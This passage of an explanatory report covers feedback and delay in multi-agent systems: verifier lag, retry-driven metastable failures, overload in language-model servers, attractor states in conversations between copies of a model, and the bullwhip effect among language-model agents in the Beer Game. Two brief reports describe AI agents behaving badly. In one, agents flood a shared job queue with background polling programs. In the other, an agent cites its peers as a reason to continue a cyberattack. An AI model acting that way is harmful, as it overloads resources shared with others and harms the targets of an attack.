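As long as averaging does not itself overshoot, the slowest-fading pattern sets the limit for the whole group. The last value is the same as in the table of ceilings above, so that table gives a safe limit for any such group. The proof assumes that any two connected agents influence each other equally, and Itkin warns that the limits may not be safe when influence runs mainly one way.

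Simulations fit the theory well. Itkin simulated a version of the model with a saturating verifier on a random network with eight ordinary agents, at lags of 1, 2 and 3. At each lag, sustained oscillation began when verification was 1.7% stronger than the predicted limit. The gap was probably identical because of the spacing of the tested values. At lag 2, the oscillation had a period of 9.38 rounds, close to the predicted 9.72. These simulations check the model's mathematics but don't provide evidence about how language models behave.

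Delay also makes a stable loop less accurate. Suppose that faulty agents raise a shared error by 5 units per round and that averaging does not reduce it. The error settles where verification cancels the increase, at 5/α. With fresh information, α = 1 is safe and the error settles at 5. At a lag of 5, α has to stay below 0.285, so the error settles above 17.5. A team that slows its verifier to make it more thorough may therefore end up with a larger error, unless the extra thoroughness reduces the amount that faulty agents add each round.

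The placement of correctors also matters. Itkin analyses a procedure that adds correctors one at a time, each where it most reduces a measure of how strongly the group responds to disturbances. The procedure achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction. On a network of three tight clusters joined by bridges, eight correctors placed this way cut the measure from 9.1 to 2.3, compared with 2.5 for random placement and 2.9 for choosing the agents with the most neighbours. However, this measure differs from stability, and Itkin did not test the procedure with language models.

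### When the agents also hear one another late

So far, only the verifier's corrections have been delayed. If messages between the agents are delayed too, averaging stops helping and starts to use up the same margin. When the two delays are equal, the strengths of averaging and verification add up, and their sum has to stay below the ceiling.

For example, suppose averaging removes 40% of a pattern per round and α is 0.3 with a lag of 2. If averaging is immediate, a is 0.6 and the ceiling on α is 0.744, so the group is well within the stable range. If averaging also lags by two rounds, while the agents' rules and the verifier stay the same, the total strength is 0.7, which exceeds the limit of 0.618, and the pattern oscillates with growing swings.

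Late averaging can destabilize even a group without a verifier. In one of Itkin's examples, averaging without delay removes 20/27 of a disagreement per round, leaving about a quarter after one round. With a delay of two rounds, the disagreement oscillates and grows by about 5% per round.

With late averaging, the critical pattern is the one that averaging corrects fastest, rather than the most persistent one, as it was with prompt averaging. *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004) shows that in the continuous case the delay must stay below π/2 divided by the fastest averaging rate in the network. Olfati-Saber and colleagues give these rates for two networks of 20 agents. In the regular network, each agent has four neighbours and the fastest rate is 6.24, so the delay limit is 0.25 time units. In the irregular network, some agents have eight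 neighbours and the fastest rate is 9.37, which lowers the limit to 0.17. The irregular network also reaches agreement more slowly, because its slowest rate is only about half as high. Adding heavily connected agents is therefore a poor way to speed up agreement when messages are late.

The way an agent uses late messages can matter as much as the length of the delay. The limits above apply if an agent compares its neighbours' old beliefs with its own equally old belief. Itkin points out that Yao and Li studied a different rule, in which each agent combines its neighbours' old beliefs with its own current one, and that their proof of convergence does not carry over.

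### Experiments with language-model agents

Itkin tested how lag affects debates about eight numerical questions with known answers. Three language-model agents revised their estimates over 21 rounds. Code outside the models computed a suggestion for each agent by taking its current estimate and subtracting α times its error some rounds earlier. The prompt told the agents to follow the suggestion and their peers, and not to use outside knowledge. Each model had 24 runs for each combination of α and lag, three per question.

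At α = 0.5, the theory predicts a stable loop at lag 0 and an unstable one at lag 5. A run counted as an overshoot if the average estimate was clearly too high at one time and clearly too low at another.

| Model | Runs that overshot at lag 5 | Runs that overshot at lag 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 96% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 96% | 4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 100% | 0% |
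| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 58% | 0% |

The estimates also varied more at the longer lag. For Qwen3.6-35B, the standard deviation of the error was 4.8 times as large, and it rose on all eight questions. The increase was statistically significant for every model except Mistral-Nemo (p = 0.07), or five of the six.

The contrast is large, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary verification than it may seem, because the code had the right answer and imposed the correction rule, and the agents had instructions to obey it. The experiment shows that language models pass on a late correction faithfully enough for the overshoot to appear. A verifier that reads a claim and writes a comment may follow quite a different rule. The overshoot also does not show that the loops were unstable. A damped loop can overshoot, and 21 rounds is less than one full oscillation at the ceiling for lag 5.

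The analysis also departed from the original plan, which was to count only runs in which the estimates moved by more than a set amount. No lag 0 runs qualified for Qwen3-14B or Mistral-7B, so the planned comparison is impossible for those models. The published comparison uses all runs, and Itkin describes it as exploratory. The archive lacks the models' raw responses, so nobody can check how often the software misread a number.

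A larger study in September 2026 came closer to ordinary fact-checking, though much of the evidence given to its verifier included the reference answer. It used 400 factual questions, 200 each from the test sets PsiloQA and TruthfulQA. Three agents debated alongside four peers that always gave wrong answers, while another copy of the same model acted as verifier, with a lag of either 0 or 5. Itkin tested whether the longer lag made the share of wrong answers fluctuate more over the last 24 of 48 recorded states.

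The study could not determine whether a longer lag increased fluctuation in factual debates, decreased it or had no effect. Agents often declined to answer, and an abstention is neither right nor wrong, so Itkin calculated the lowest and highest results that any scoring of the missing answers could produce. The change in fluctuation could lie anywhere from −0.21 to +0.21 on PsiloQA, and from −0.14 to +0.13 on TruthfulQA. In a later analysis, agents abstained slightly less often on TruthfulQA at the longer lag (11.6% of cases instead of 12.8%), but accuracy did not clearly change.

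### The indexing error and the withdrawn claims

The numerical experiment contained an indexing error. The code counted the delay from the new state it was computing, whereas the theory counts from the current one, so the runs labelled 1 and 6 had real lags of 0 and 5. The main comparison still holds, because α = 0.5 is stable at both short lags and unstable at both long ones. But at short lags one round of delay makes a large difference, since the ceiling on α is 2 at lag 0 and only 1 at lag 1. Itkin had classed the runs with α = 1.5 and the short lag as unstable, but the theory predicts a damped oscillation at their real lag of 0.

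The revision corrected or withdrew several other claims:

| Earlier claim | Revised position |
|---|---|
| Only a weak and prompt correction is stable | Incorrect, because a strong correction at lag 0 can also be stable |
| Equal communication and verification delays are the worst design | Withdrawn as a general rule, though the ceiling for equal delays stands |
| Factual debates cannot oscillate, because an error cannot be less than zero | True in the simplified model only if nothing keeps pushing the agents toward error |
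| An analysis of debate logs partly recovered the model's coefficients | Withdrawn, because the reported figures measured something else |
| The numerical debates showed bounded cycles | Not established, because the runs were too short |

A small example refutes the most reassuring of these claims, the one about factual debates. Suppose a steady push adds 1 to the error each round, and the verifier subtracts the error as it stood one round earlier, up to a maximum of 2. If the error can't fall below zero, it runs through 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 and repeats. The agents reach the truth in every cycle but lose it again because the verifier responds to the push one round too late.

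## Positive feedback: escalation, and overload that outlasts its trigger

When feedback is positive and the loop gain is above one, a change keeps growing in the same direction, as the two booksellers' prices did, usually until it reaches a limit. If the loop gain falls below one near that limit, the system settles at a second resting point and stays there even after the original disturbance ends.

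Engineers call a system with two stable states *bistable*. A light switch is an example. Its spring holds the lever in either position, and the lever snaps back after a light touch. A push that moves the lever past a *tipping point* somewhere in the middle carries it to the other side. In computer systems, one of the two stable states is often a failed state, and its stability makes it resist small attempts at repair.

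### A worked example with retries

Suppose a group of agents sends 80 new requests per second to a service that can complete 100. If more than 100 attempts arrive in a second, the service completes only 60, because it wastes effort on attempts it cannot finish in time. An agent whose attempt fails tries again one second later, up to three times. This policy is reasonable for a single agent, since most failures are brief.

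Normally, all 80 requests succeed and none are retried. The table shows what happens if 40 extra requests arrive in one second.

| Second | New requests | Retries | Total attempts | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 140 | 60 |
| 3 | 80 | 80 | 160 | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 100 | 180 | 60 |
| 5 | 80 | 106 | 186 | 60 |
| 8 | 80 | 120 | 200 | 60 |
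| Eventually | 80 | 125 | 205 | 60 |

The surge is over by second 2, but by then retries have replaced it. Failed attempts lead to retries, which cause more failures, until the limit of four attempts per request stops the growth. In the final state the service completes 60 of every 80 requests, so a quarter of them fail all four times. If f is the chance that one attempt fails, then f⁴ = 0.25 and f is about 0.707. Only 29.3% of attempts succeed, so completing 60 requests takes about 205 attempts.

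The tipping point is 100 attempts per second. A surge to exactly 100 has no lasting effect, but a surge to 101 causes the collapse, because 41 attempts fail and the next second brings 121. The overloaded state is stable, so attempts return to 205 per second after a brief rise to 250 or drop to 150.

Without retries, the service would be back to normal in second 2, having lost the 60 requests that failed during the surge. It also recovers if the agents' total retries are capped at 10% of new requests, since 80 + 8 is below 100 however many requests fail. Limiting each request to one retry does not end the overload, because retries still increase with failures. The load settles at 120 attempts per second, half of which fail.

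With three retries allowed, operators could also end the overload by turning requests away, but they would have to cut new requests to below about 62 per second. At 100 attempts and 60 completions per second, 40% of attempts fail, so each new request produces 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 = 1.624 attempts, and 100 ÷ 1.624 is 61.6. At 60 new requests per second, the service recovers in the twelfth second and can then carry 80 again. Whether the service can handle 80 requests per second therefore depends on what happened to it earlier, a property called *hysteresis*.

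### The trigger and the loop that sustains the failure

In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) gave the name *metastable failure* to a breakdown that continues after its trigger has gone. Drawing on years of operating large systems, they argued that outages that look different share a structure in which a trigger pushes the system into a bad state and a feedback loop keeps it there.

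They also identify the root cause as "the sustaining feedback loop, rather than the trigger", because many triggers lead to the same failure and removing the loop therefore prevents more outages than removing any one trigger. The engineer Marc Brooker (2021), who quotes this passage on his blog, considers the claim uncontroversial. In the retry example, a software update that slowed the service for a second would have done the same damage as the surge. But their argument is about preventing the next outage, and the trigger may still matter a good deal to someone who wants to know who should pay for the last one.

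In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports to see how common this pattern is. They examined 22 failures at 11 organizations and found that metastable failures caused at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers' errors and hidden bugs accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and load surges were involved in about 35% of incidents. The longest outage lasted just over three days. The counts are approximate because many reports gave few details and the researchers had to judge which failures qualified.

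Their model has a *stable* range, where the system recovers from any temporary overload, and a *vulnerable* range, where it works well until a trigger causes an overload that persists after the trigger ends. In the retry example, the service is stable below about 62 new requests per second and vulnerable from there up to 100. Operators run systems in the vulnerable range on purpose because it is cheaper. A database that handles 300 requests per second can serve 3,000 if a cache (a store of recent answers) answers 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

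In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) object that "self-sustaining overload" describes a symptom. They define the underlying metastable fault as a cycle of components in which each one tends to stabilize when its surroundings behave well, but can unsettle the next while doing so. Within their model, they prove that every metastable failure requires such a cycle, but whether a failure occurs also depends on the order in which the system handles its work. In their simulated retry storm, a server can handle 35 requests per step, 30 new ones arrive each step, and clients retry every four steps. After a large enough surge, the queue fills with retries of requests that the server has already answered, and the server answers them again. If it handled new requests first, it would recover, even with the same retry rule and the same cycle.

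This suggests that calling the loop the root cause is still not specific enough, at least for someone who has to fix it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also describe a failure at a gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept oscillating but nothing looked like an overload.

Current AI agents seem to have trouble with this kind of diagnosis. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that repair failing computer systems, includes metastable failures that combine a trigger with a resource limit that sustains the damage. The agents sometimes restored service, but none identified the interaction between the trigger and the limit. In the one run where OpenAI's Codex found the resource limit, it blamed only the limit.

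### Overload in the servers that run agents

*Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reproduced metastable failures in vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, with an experiment close to the retry example. Calls arrived at 0.6 times the server's capacity, except during a 107-second surge at 2.7 times capacity. The calling program stopped waiting after 120 seconds and retried up to three times. Four attempts per call raise the load from 0.6 to 2.4 times capacity.

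Without retries, the main model's service recovered eight to nine minutes after the surge. With retries, the server delivered none of the calls that arrived in the next twelve minutes. The result was the same for all three models tested. Smaller surges left room for recovery:

| Size of surge | Models that recovered without retries | Models that recovered with retries |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × capacity | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
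| 2 × capacity | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 2.7 × capacity | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The tipping point is roughly where the time needed to clear the backlog equals the callers' 120-second timeout. The largest surge left about 182 seconds of work in the queue, so a call that joined at the end timed out before its turn. The smallest left 54 seconds, well within the timeout. The boundary is uncertain because Zhang and Wang ran each combination in this comparison only once.

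Canceling the work for callers that had stopped waiting did not restore service in any run. On the one model that Zhang and Wang traced in detail, a retry typically reached the processor less than half a second before its deadline, so the server kept starting work for callers that were about to disconnect. Limiting retries to 10% of first attempts did restore service, as it does in the arithmetic above.

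Like retries, limited server memory can keep an overload going after its trigger has passed. An agent typically resends its whole conversation with every step, so the server saves work by keeping the already processed part in memory. In Huang and Liu (2026), *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, a typical step took about 0.15 seconds of initial processing if the earlier text was still in memory and about 2 seconds if it was not. When the server slows down, each agent takes longer to finish, so more agents are active at once. Their conversations no longer fit in memory together, so the server discards some of them, has to process them again from the beginning, and slows down further.

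Huang and Liu ran 12 pairs of simulations on a real server, using a program that imitated agents' sessions. Both runs in a pair had the same sessions arriving at the same times, at about 70% of what the server could sustain, but one run also received five minutes of extra sessions. In nine pairs, only the run with the extra sessions broke down for good. In two pairs both runs did, and in one pair neither did. By the end of a 90-minute run, a healthy server found about 95% of the earlier text in memory and had fewer than ten active sessions, while a failed one found about 12% and had more than a hundred.

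This paired comparison is stronger evidence than an outage report because the two servers faced identical demand after the burst. Apart from the ordinary randomness between runs, the difference an hour later must therefore come from their history. When Huang and Liu switched off the memory of earlier text and scaled the load to match, the backlog shrank after the burst. With the memory on, they estimated that the rate of new sessions would have to fall to a little over a third of the original before a failed server could begin to reduce its backlog. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (2026) independently found the same failure in a different serving setup. By Huang and Liu's account, a ten-minute surge in that setup cut useful output by about 88% for the following hour.

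The clients in both experiments were simple programs that followed fixed rules. Language-model agents may be harder on a server. *A Case for Simulation-Driven Resilience in Agentic Data Systems* (Charapko, Demirbas and Vig, 2026) argues that an agent treats a failed database query as a problem to solve. It may rewrite the query, split it into several or try a more expensive one, and each version looks like a new request, so rules that detect repeats miss it. This is plausible, but the paper is arguing for a research programme. It proposes a simulated client with a "frustration index" that rises with each failure, and how quickly real agents escalate remains to be measured.

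### Agents that flooded a job queue

In one of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, language-model agents had to submit jobs to a shared system with limited bandwidth, and they overloaded it. Anthropic reports that when the agents had no other way to coordinate, they soon set up background programs that polled the queue (repeatedly asked it to take a job) 30 times per second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. A single program polling at that rate would take about 22 hours to send that many requests, while two dozen would take less than an hour.

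Reinforcement could produce this. Suppose ten agents each send one request per second, and the queue accepts a request at random whenever it has room. Each agent gets a tenth of the places. If one agent sends 30 requests per second, its share rises to 30 out of 39, or 77%, and each other agent's share falls to under 3%. The others then have an incentive to do the same. Once they all have, each is back to a tenth of the places, but the queue receives 30 times the original traffic. An agent that slowed down alone would get almost nothing, so the flood persists without any outside trigger.

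This account is an interpretation of the measured request counts. Anthropic does not say whether the agents sped up in response to one another or each chose a high rate at the start. It also does not report removing some of the load to see whether the rest would subside. The experiment therefore shows that the agents themselves caused severe congestion, but does not establish that it was a metastable failure.

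### Why similar agents tip a system together

Anthropic attributes part of the problem to agents being "low variance", meaning that copies of one model tend to do the same thing in similar situations. In an early version of a game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents that came online together gave their code branches the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everybody does, the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment.

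Similarity matters because whether a system tips into overload depends on its peak load, which can be too high even when the average is harmless. In the retry example, suppose 100 agents lose their connections at the same instant. If they reconnect at random times over the next ten seconds, they add about 10 attempts per second to the usual 80, and the service can handle the load. If they all wait exactly one second, they add 100 at once and the service collapses. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several AI providers, describes how agents that retry at the same fixed interval return in waves and keep hitting the provider's limit. Its demonstration simulates 100 agents switching at once to a provider that accepts 15 requests per minute. Adding a random delay to each retry breaks up the waves.

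Gain also rises when agents make similar decisions. Suppose 30 agents each switch to a backup service when the main one becomes too slow, and their limits are spread evenly between one and four seconds. If the response time rises by a tenth of a second, about one agent switches. If all 30 had the same limit of two seconds, a rise from 1.95 to 2.05 seconds would make them all switch. Each agent is as sensitive as before, but near two seconds the group's response to a small change is 30 times as large. A loop that is stable by a wide margin when the agents' limits vary can therefore have a gain far above 1 when the limits are identical.

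Anthropic's examples show that copies make similar choices, which is only indirect evidence about gain. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all run on the same model. Agents can also become alike by imitation. William Anderson (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue a cyberattack in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, though he adds that it is unclear how strongly such behavior spreads.

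### Conversations between copies of one model

Agents can also reinforce each other through what they write. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a report published with the model, describes an experiment in which researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them almost no instructions beyond telling them that they were free to do as they liked. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or empty messages. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this. It called the end state the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An *attractor* is a state or set of states toward which a system tends to move.

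The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations of 30 turns, on average 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Even in automated tests that gave the model a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, when they had thanked each other but not yet reached the final stage.

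Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that these conversations drift because repetition amplifies a small bias, as when an AI system repeatedly copies its own pictures until they become caricatures. If each reply were 10% warmer than the one before, the warmth would double in about seven replies and reach 17 times its original level after 30. That would fit both the slow start and the extreme end. But nobody has measured such a factor in these conversations, and "warmth" has no agreed unit. The model might instead have a habit of moving from one topic to the next in long conversations, whatever its partner writes. One could test this by giving one copy fixed, neutral replies. If it still drifted, the feedback loop would not be needed to explain the drift.

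Later models still have favourite topics, but different ones. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models.

| Model | Most common main topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
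| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | about 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |

The lower figure for Opus 4 is compatible with the original one, because the instructions differed and a conversation can mention consciousness while having another main topic. The spread across models suggests that where a conversation ends up depends on the model, which counts against the idea that two language models in conversation must end in spiritual language.

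In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for such destinations more systematically. Pairs of agents debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and software converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style. After adjusting for topic, they compared where the conversations ended. When both agents ran on the same model, the conversations started close together and moved apart into regions typical of each model. For every model, the distance to the nearest other model's region was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of its own endings, on their scale. The pattern held when they removed the debating roles and when they repeated some of the conversations.

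That is good evidence that the end points are reproducible, and so partly predictable. Like the matching prices in Anthropic's pricing game, it does not establish that they are stable. It is also weak evidence of positive feedback, because a conversation can approach its end point in steadily shrinking steps, as the writer and reviewer did in the first row of their table. Ko and Geiping mention the amplification of small biases only as a possible explanation.

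*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports on conversations of up to 25 turns between pairs of models. Most stayed coherent for a while, until one model produced a bland phrase, the other repeated it, and the two copied each other to the end. Some conversations never became repetitive, and the others did so at widely different points.

Replacing one of the models can change where a conversation ends up. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, each tended to move toward the region its partner reached when talking to itself, but some moved more than others. GPT-4.1 nano moved easily, while Claude Haiku moved less and drew its partners toward its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation.

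## Amplification along a chain of agents

A disturbance can also grow from one agent to the next along a chain, even if it soon dies out at each of them. Suppose each agent's output swings a third more widely than its input. That would hardly look like an overreaction in a single agent, but the swings are 2.4 times as wide after three steps and nearly 18 times as wide after ten. People amplify swings by roughly a third per step in the best-known experiment on this effect.

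### The Beer Game

The Beer Distribution Game, or Beer Game, simulates a supply chain with four players: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. It grew out of the engineer Jay Forrester's work at MIT in the late 1950s. *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman, 2015) begins with the problem behind the game, which is that factory production often fluctuates more than consumers' purchases.

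Each week, every player receives an order from the next player down the chain, ships what it can, and decides how much to order from the next player up or, at the factory, how much to brew. Orders and shipments take time, so beer arrives at least three weeks after a player orders it. Each week, storing a case costs $0.50 and owing one to a customer costs $1. The team tries to minimize its total cost, but the players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what consumers buy. Each player is part of a delayed feedback loop, because an order returns weeks later as a delivery, which changes the stock and therefore the next order.

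*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analysed 11 games played by 44 people, including students and senior executives. Consumers bought four cases a week until week 5, then eight a week from then on. This increase set off swings that lasted about 21 weeks each. The factory's orders peaked at 32 cases on average, so a rise of 4 cases at one end of the chain became a rise of 28 at the other. The variance of the factory's orders was 5.5 times that of the retailer's. Their standard deviation was therefore about 2.3 times as large, equivalent to growth of about a third at each of the three steps between retailer and factory. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings and the same limited information.

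The players' main mistake was to overlook beer that was already on its way. Sterman found that the following rule explained about 71% of the variation in their orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order)

As in the delay equations, α is the strength of the correction. The new term, β, is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. It averaged 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of the beer on order. Sterman compares the players to a diner who is still hungry and orders another meal each time the waiter passes.

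Suppose two players are each 30 cases short and deliveries take three weeks. Each week, both order enough to replace what they sell, plus two-thirds of the shortage they see. The player who ignores beer already on order sees the same shortage each week and orders 20 extra cases three times, for a total of 60. The player who counts the beer on order orders 20 extra cases, then 6.7, then 2.2, for a total of about 29.

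One factory player in the study had an α of 0.65 and a β of zero. That α exceeds the stability ceilings given earlier for lags of two rounds (0.618) and three (0.445). When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, this player's rose from 4 to 50. Another factory player, with an α of 0.35, counted all the beer on order and placed orders that varied 15% less than the distributor's. Counting everything on order also makes strong corrections safe. In Sterman's simulations, the lowest-cost version of the rule closed the whole gap every week.

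After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what consumers had bought. Most drew a large wave that peaked at between 12 and 40 cases and then slumped, and the players furthest from the consumers tended to draw the biggest waves. Most blamed their results on this imagined demand, and few suggested that their own decisions had caused the swings. Some refused to believe the real figures. Many thought better demand forecasts would have helped, but even with a perfect forecast, a player who ignores the beer already on order will order too much. An agent asked to explain swings in its own feedback loop may likewise misidentify the cause.

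### How a sensible forecast amplifies demand

According to *The Bullwhip Effect* by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, executives at Procter & Gamble called this growth in variation the *bullwhip effect*. They had noticed that families used Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate, but retailers' orders varied a good deal and the orders that reached the company varied even more. The usual measure is the *bullwhip ratio*, the variance of the orders an agent places divided by the variance of the demand it receives. A ratio above one means amplification.

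Players who forget their orders are not the only cause. Chen and colleagues analysed a retailer who counts everything on order and forecasts demand by averaging the last p periods. She sets a target of L times that average, where L is the number of periods that her stock has to cover. Each period she orders whatever brings her stock, plus the goods on order, up to the target. Her bullwhip ratio is then

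ratio ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With L = 4 and p = 5, the ratio is at least 3.88. To see why, suppose weekly demand is normally 100 cases and jumps to 110 for one week. This raises the five-week average by 2 and the target by four times that, or 8. The retailer orders 110 cases to replace what she sold and 8 to reach the new target, 118 in all. Five weeks later, the unusual week drops out of the average, the target falls by 8, and she orders 92. So each week's demand affects her orders twice, once multiplied by 1.8 and once by −0.8. If demand is independent from week to week, the variance of her orders is 1.8² + 0.8² = 3.88 times the variance of demand.

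The formula assumes that demand varies randomly around a constant average, independently in each period and with high values as likely as low ones. It also assumes that every order takes the same time to arrive and that the retailer can return excess stock for free, since the rule sometimes produces a negative order. Chen and colleagues report that assuming free returns made little difference in simulations. The ratio is exact if the target contains only the forecast, and a lower bound if the retailer also adds a safety margin based on how much demand has varied. In lecture slides titled *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, Simchi-Levi, one of the four researchers, defines L as the delivery time plus one, so L = 4 means a delivery time of three periods.

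This retailer's behaviour is stable, since one unusual week affects her orders for only a few weeks. But her supplier forecasts from her orders, and the next supplier from his, so the lower bounds multiply. Variance grows more slowly if every stage can see what consumers buy. The table gives the variance of each stage's orders as a multiple of the variance in consumer demand, with L = 4, p = 5 and no safety margins.

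| Stage | Each forecasts from the orders it receives | Each forecasts from consumer demand |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 3.88 | 3.88 |
| Wholesaler | at least 15.1 | 9.3 |
| Distributor | at least 58 | 17.3 |
| Factory | at least 227 | 27.9 |

Sharing the consumer data removes most, but not all, of the amplification at the factory. Averaging over 20 weeks instead of five also reduces amplification, to a ratio of 1.48 per stage, but it makes the retailer slow to notice a lasting change. If she never updated her target, her orders would repeat the demand she saw and the ratio would be one.

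People amplify swings in demand even when they have no reason to revise their forecasts. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all the players how likely each level of demand was and removed the other usual operational causes, but the bullwhip effect persisted.

### Language models in the Beer Game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced all four players with language-model agents. To test reliability, they ran the same 25-week game 30 times for each model, with identical demand and instructions. The results differed widely from run to run:

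| Agents | Mean cost | Worst run | Standard deviation, as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget cap | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences the *agent bullwhip*. The ordinary bullwhip ratio compares how much orders vary from week to week within one game, whereas the agent bullwhip concerns how much the order for a given position and week varies *between* games that should be the same. With Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, this variation in week 15 was barely visible for the retailer, larger for the wholesaler, and larger still for the distributor and the factory. It also grew over time at each position, because an early difference in one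 order changes the stock and backlog on which later orders depend.

The same pattern appeared when consumers bought exactly four cases every week, so the agents themselves must have caused the disturbance. Each agent adds its own randomness to what it receives, an effect that Long and colleagues analyse in a simplified inventory model. For example, if each of the four stages doubles the variance it receives and then adds one unit of its own, the factory's variance is 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 times the retailer's. If each stage instead passed on the variance unchanged, the factory's would still be four times the retailer's, because each of the four agents would have added one unit.

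To reduce the variation between runs, Long and colleagues sampled each order several times and used the most common answer, but neither 10 nor 100 samples helped. They conclude that the model lacks a sound ordering policy. It overreacts to backlogs and neglects goods on order, so more samples repeat the same poor reasoning. This is probably part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because an agent that always gave the same answer in the same situation would produce 30 identical games, however bad its policy. Some randomness must have remained in the chosen orders, perhaps when two order sizes were almost equally likely, and the chain then amplified it.

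A budget cap worked better. When an agent runs out of stock and tries to place a huge order, the cap stops the order before it reaches the next agent. In 20-week games, it reduced average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. In the 25-week games with Qwen-3 4B, the reduction was 22%, and the worst run cost 45% less. However, that cap limited each agent's spending to twice the total consumer demand, which nobody knows in advance in a real supply chain. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a cap can be too loose to help or too tight to let agents meet real demand.

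The researchers changed the policy itself by further training Qwen-3 4B on many simulated games with random demand, making decisions that led to lower costs more likely. They used all four positions to train one shared model, but in the test games each agent again saw only its own position. As the table shows, this training cut the average cost by 40% and the worst cost by more than half. No order in the test games reached 100 cases, even without a cap.

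Training a separate model for each position on that position's own costs did not produce a stable chain, and gave worse results than no training at all. Long and colleagues attribute the better results of a single shared model to system-wide cost information. But they also state that their main results come from a version that rewarded each agent for its own later costs. The improvement may therefore have come mostly from training one model on the experience of all four positions.

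### Comparisons with human teams

The best agents had lower costs than people. With a budget cap and access to current consumer demand, one small Qwen model averaged $652 in the 20-week game, about 80% less than the $3,207 average of 11 student teams and also less than the $695.50 spent by the best team. The model is named Qwen-3 4B in the text but Qwen2.5 3B in the appendix.

The human average is a weak benchmark, though, because a few very costly games dominate it. The students' costs ranged up to $8,784.50, even after Long and colleagues excluded a team that spent $208,920. GPT-5 mini, without a cap or extra information, averaged $2,142, which is a third less than the students' average but more than the $1,735 their median team spent.

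Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found a similar pattern in the variance of orders. They tested two DeepSeek and two GPT models in teams of four identical agents, with 32 games of 20 weeks for each set-up. Consumer demand varied randomly between zero and eight cases a week. Order variance rose by 74% to 82% along the chain. The models' average variance was between 29 and 58, compared with 1,148 and 8,434 in two studies of people. The medians were much closer, at 12 to 23 for the models and 20 to 31 for the people. The models mainly avoided the rare, extreme failures that inflate the human averages.

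This is consistent with *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025), which compared language models with people in nine operations experiments, one of them based on the Beer Game. The models usually reproduced the direction of an effect but not the spread of human responses, so their lower variance does not show that they understand the chain better. Jiang and colleagues found that all their teams gave too little weight to goods on order, as Sterman's players had, but a simple written rule that subtracts incoming shipments from each order showed no statistically significant amplification in the same game.

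A more capable agent doesn't necessarily help either. When Jiang and colleagues replaced one of four basic models with a stronger reasoning model, results improved modestly if the stronger model was the retailer. In the other positions, it lowered its own costs but raised order variance and the cost of the whole chain. Using the stronger model in all four positions reduced both order variance and total cost. Good performance on isolated decisions also doesn't reliably predict good performance in a chain. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 and a small Gemini model largely avoided common human biases when they stocked a product for a single sales period, but did poorly at limiting the bullwhip effect.

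### What information to share

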